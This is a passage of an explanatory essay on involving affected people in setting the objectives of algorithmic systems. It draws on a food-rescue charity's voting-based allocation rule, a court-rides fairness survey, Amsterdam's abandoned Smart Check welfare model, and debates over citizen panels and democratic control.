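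From these answers, the researchers estimated a set of weights for each person. An organisation with characteristics x₁ to x₈ scores

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

and the β's are the weights that best fit the person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people compared the two versions on new cases, and ten of them preferred the one estimated from their choices.

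When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every eligible organisation, and software combines the rankings using the *Borda rule*. If there are m organisations, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice. Almost all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. The average of their proposals gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had more influence than all the donors together.

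The researchers tested the combined rule on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff's actual decisions | Participants' combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = equal shares, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

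In the simulation, the charity could share food more evenly and also shorten the drives, so the old pattern probably came more from habit than from a real conflict between the goals. But the simulation checked only whether an organisation took that kind of food and was open at the time. It couldn't test whether a volunteer would agree to drive there, and the researchers still had to try the rule in practice.

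The exercise also revealed value judgements that the charity's staff hadn't noticed. According to *WeBuildAI*, some employees had been favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers cared just as much about need.

The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues planned to include the people themselves in a later version.

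### Rides to court

People in the United States can be jailed for missing a court date, and some miss it because they have no way of getting there. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) examines how a public defender's office might spend money on rides. In a simulation based on records from Santa Clara County, California, rides went to the clients for whom each dollar would most improve attendance. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away, so with a budget of $80,000 the office would spend an average of $5.38 on each Vietnamese client and $7.40 on each white client.

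The researchers surveyed 136 Americans about this trade-off, using an imaginary place where half the residents are Black, half are white, and Black residents live further from the court. Respondents chose from a range of plans, some of which got more people to court while others gave more rides to Black clients. Most were willing to accept somewhat lower attendance to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted Black clients to get about half the rides, though people within each party disagreed widely.

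An invented example shows how an answer like this can enter a formula. Let the gap be the number of percentage points between Black clients' share of the rides and 50%, and let the office maximise

extra appearances − λ × gap.

| Black clients' share of rides | Extra appearances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 40 − 20λ |
| 40% | 38 | 38 − 10λ |
| 50% | 34 | 34 |

The middle plan scores highest when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4. Someone who picks it would give up 0.2 of an appearance to close the gap by one point, but not 0.4. In the full version, the gap is a difference in spending per person, and each group can have its own λ. Software then searches for the highest-scoring plan within the office's budget. If all rides cost the same, the best plan sets a cut-off for each group and gives rides to the people in it whose attendance would improve most.

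This formula can't represent the answers of some respondents, who wanted Black clients to get more than half of the rides. It penalises a departure from equal shares in either direction, so no value of λ would lead the office to give Black clients 60% of the rides if that also reduced attendance. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that designers could aim for a different share, but the designers would first have to notice that people wanted a different share.

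The survey asked only how to distribute rides, so respondents couldn't say that courts should instead discourage judges from issuing arrest warrants when someone misses a hearing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think this may be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail. US law may also prevent officials from using race to decide who gets a ride.

### What the answers depend on

People can give different answers depending on how they are asked. When one employee of the food charity wrote her own scoring rule, she favoured poorer areas. When she compared pairs of organisations, she thought about the daily work and favoured short drives. She eventually decided that the comparisons were closer to her real view. A man who worked for a recipient organisation chose his written rule because he thought policy should come from principles, even though the rule predicted only 76% of his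 later answers and the model built from his comparisons predicted 90%.

People's answers also depend on which facts they see. Lee and colleagues didn't tell participants whether an organisation was a shelter or a food pantry, because knowing this might have prompted assumptions about the race, sex or age of its clients. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that participants couldn't give shelters priority.

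Even the list of options can change the result. Suppose five residents use the Borda rule to decide which of three households facing eviction should get help. Three of them rank B first, C second and D third. The other two rank C first, D second and B third. C wins with 7 points, against 6 for B and 2 for D. If D, which nobody ranked first, finds the rent elsewhere and drops off the list, B beats C by three votes to two and gets the help instead.

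It can still be worth asking people. Officials who set a weight alone also respond to how their staff present the options, and usually nobody tests how much. Before using people's answers, a city could ask the question in two ways, check whether the answers agree, and show people the decisions their answers would produce.

Averaging public opinion can also hide the views of the people a system affects. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) found that welfare claimants were consistently less willing than other people to let AI make decisions about benefits, by up to 9 points. If one resident in ten claims benefits, a 9-point gap lowers the city-wide average by less than one point, so officials who looked only at the average would hardly notice the claimants' views. Sympathetic outsiders may not be able to speak for claimants either. Claimants generally guessed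 other people's answers accurately, but other people misjudged what claimants thought, even when paid for accurate guesses.

A city can report each group's answers separately, or give the people most affected more votes, as the food charity did with its different groups. Choosing the number of votes is another value judgement, though at least people can see it. Letting claimants challenge decisions later may not be enough to win them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly and didn't overcome the objections of those affected.

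### Amsterdam's welfare check

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, software for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and investigators could then demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with serious errors.

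The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would face further checks.

The city also had to define fairness for the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version.

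| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the third measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its data scientists then changed how much different past cases counted in training, which nearly removed the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

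In 2023 the city tried the model on almost 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain.

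A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. That was why Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

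### Advice about the details and advice about the aim

The city had presented its plans in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also thought searching everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent.

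The developers responded to a demand to abandon the system by removing age and some other variables, then carried on. The consultation changed which variables the model used, but not what it predicted or whether the city tested it.

The city had a case for continuing. Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and people who are overpaid can end up in debt when they have to repay the money. The city predicted that the system would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the idea, partly because its members feared another scandal like those caused by earlier Dutch welfare software. A government can reasonably overrule an advisory body, especially if elected politicians have considered its objections. But members of Amsterdam's elected city council heard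 about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The people who objected wanted the city to work on different problems. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates were more worried about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and about how much claimants had to document. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city on its AI systems, asked why it didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Adjusting the fairness of Smart Check could not have addressed his question. The software he described might use many of the same records as Smart Check, but with a different target variable.

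According to the overview on openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the project, and the council's fear of discrimination proved justified. But Groot Wassink stopped the project after seeing the pilot's results, 20 months after the council's advice. If the results had shown equal treatment, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's objection that the checks were disproportionate would have been just as strong.

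Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check, also leaves out the council's advice to stop. It marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and more accurate selection among the system's advantages.

### Panels that decide

The democratic control that Kasy proposes could take several forms. One is *sortition*, choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts do with juries. A random but representative group of stakeholders would meet regularly, learn about the issue and make decisions. Another is *liquid democracy*, in which everyone can vote on an issue or give their vote to someone else, who can pass it on. A claimant in Amsterdam who had no time for meetings could give her vote to van der Vliet.

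Kasy answers the common objection that ordinary people lack the expertise by arguing that they need to understand the decision problem, not the mathematics. In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book, Tao (2026) responds that knowing what a system maximises may not reveal what it does. For instance, a model that predicts exam results might rely on a pattern that nobody can see from its stated purpose.

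In the Smart Check case, the Participation Council understood the aim well enough to make a serious argument against it, without any training in statistics. But the reversal of the bias, which appeared only in the pilot, surprised even the people who built the model. A citizen panel would therefore need test results for each group and the power to reconsider its decision when new results arrived.

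The time and money needed are a more serious obstacle. The food charity's participants attended four or five individual sessions over a year, and 8 of the 23 left before the end. The process produced one rule with eight factors, while Allegheny County's rental assistance model used about 7,000 facts about each person. No government could do this for every system it runs. A government could reserve panels for the aims and main weights of systems that affect people's income, homes or families, and leave the rest to its staff. Amsterdam's spending on Smart Check suggests that lack of money isn't always the obstacle.

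Unequal power is harder to deal with. The organisation that sets up a panel usually chooses the question, and a panel allowed only to choose between fairness measures can't reject the system. Random selection doesn't guarantee that the people most affected will be on the panel. If 4% of residents claim welfare, a panel of 25 drawn from the whole city will include one claimant on average, and more than a third of such panels will have none. The city could draw half the members from among claimants, but it would have to defend that proportion to everyone else. Members with little money may need pay, childcare or transport to take part.

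Companies may also resist, because they have little reason to give up control over the objective. Kasy therefore wants laws that give stakeholders a voice. Tao notes that the book lists possible agents of change, including workers and consumers, but doesn't give a full plan for the institutions needed.

Even a well-run panel can choose a bad objective. A majority might want the city to investigate migrants twice as often as other applicants. A careful survey would measure that preference accurately, but majority support wouldn't make it fair. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting what participants can choose by *public reason*, meaning principles that everyone could accept, but they leave open how to set those limits. Courts and anti-discrimination laws already set some of them.

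Within such limits, a vote can still give people a reason to accept a decision they dislike. One volunteer at the food charity discovered that the staff gave little weight to the things she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. This made her trust the charity less, but she still considered the combined rule fair because everyone had helped make it. She might reasonably have felt differently if an engineer alone had chosen the weights.

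### Whether participation changes what gets built

Recent surveys of the field disagree about how much influence participants have. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 AI projects that involved affected people or frontline workers. These participants most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped develop the model. This suggests that people can join early enough to influence the objective. However, the atlas includes only projects that documented how participants could affect decisions, so it can't show how often organisations ignore participants. The searches were also mainly in English and German.

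*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* is much more pessimistic. Besides Allegheny County's child welfare tool, it examines Project Green Light, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, where public participation was fully documented but changed nothing. Pandey and Saxena, who wrote the paper, blame the way agencies keep records. Officials can easily count who attended a meeting and sort comments into themes, but a demand not to build the system doesn't fit these categories, so it tends to drop out of the record.

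Amsterdam only partly fits this explanation. The city's overview plainly records that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, so better records wouldn't have helped much. The council lacked the power to make the city act on its advice.

Asking people for advice and then ignoring it can also make them less willing to give it again. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations lead nowhere. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, said she was "beyond exhausted". Amsterdam's Participation Council stopped working with the Smart Check team after six months.

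People without formal power can put pressure on those who have it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's algorithm register, notes that civil society groups have no authority over the city but can try to influence policymakers and ombudsmen. In early November 2023, De Zwart wrote to Amsterdam officials and the city council, urging them to end Smart Check. Groot Wassink stopped it later that month, though the pilot's results may have influenced his decision more than the letter did.

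Participatory design began in Scandinavia. Pandey and Saxena describe an early project there, UTOPIA, that produced a legal agreement backed by trade unions. The workers' views carried weight because the unions had power that didn't depend on the employer's goodwill.

The closest modern equivalent in their study is a law in Oakland, California, on police use of surveillance technology. They consider it one of the strongest US laws for involving residents in decisions about buying such technology, and Oakland is the only one of their three cases where participation partly worked. But the law makes an exception for emergencies ("exigent circumstances"), and the activists who had campaigned for it immediately saw that the police could use this to avoid public scrutiny. A city that gives residents a veto over an objective will also have to decide who can declare an emergency and when the veto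 resumes.
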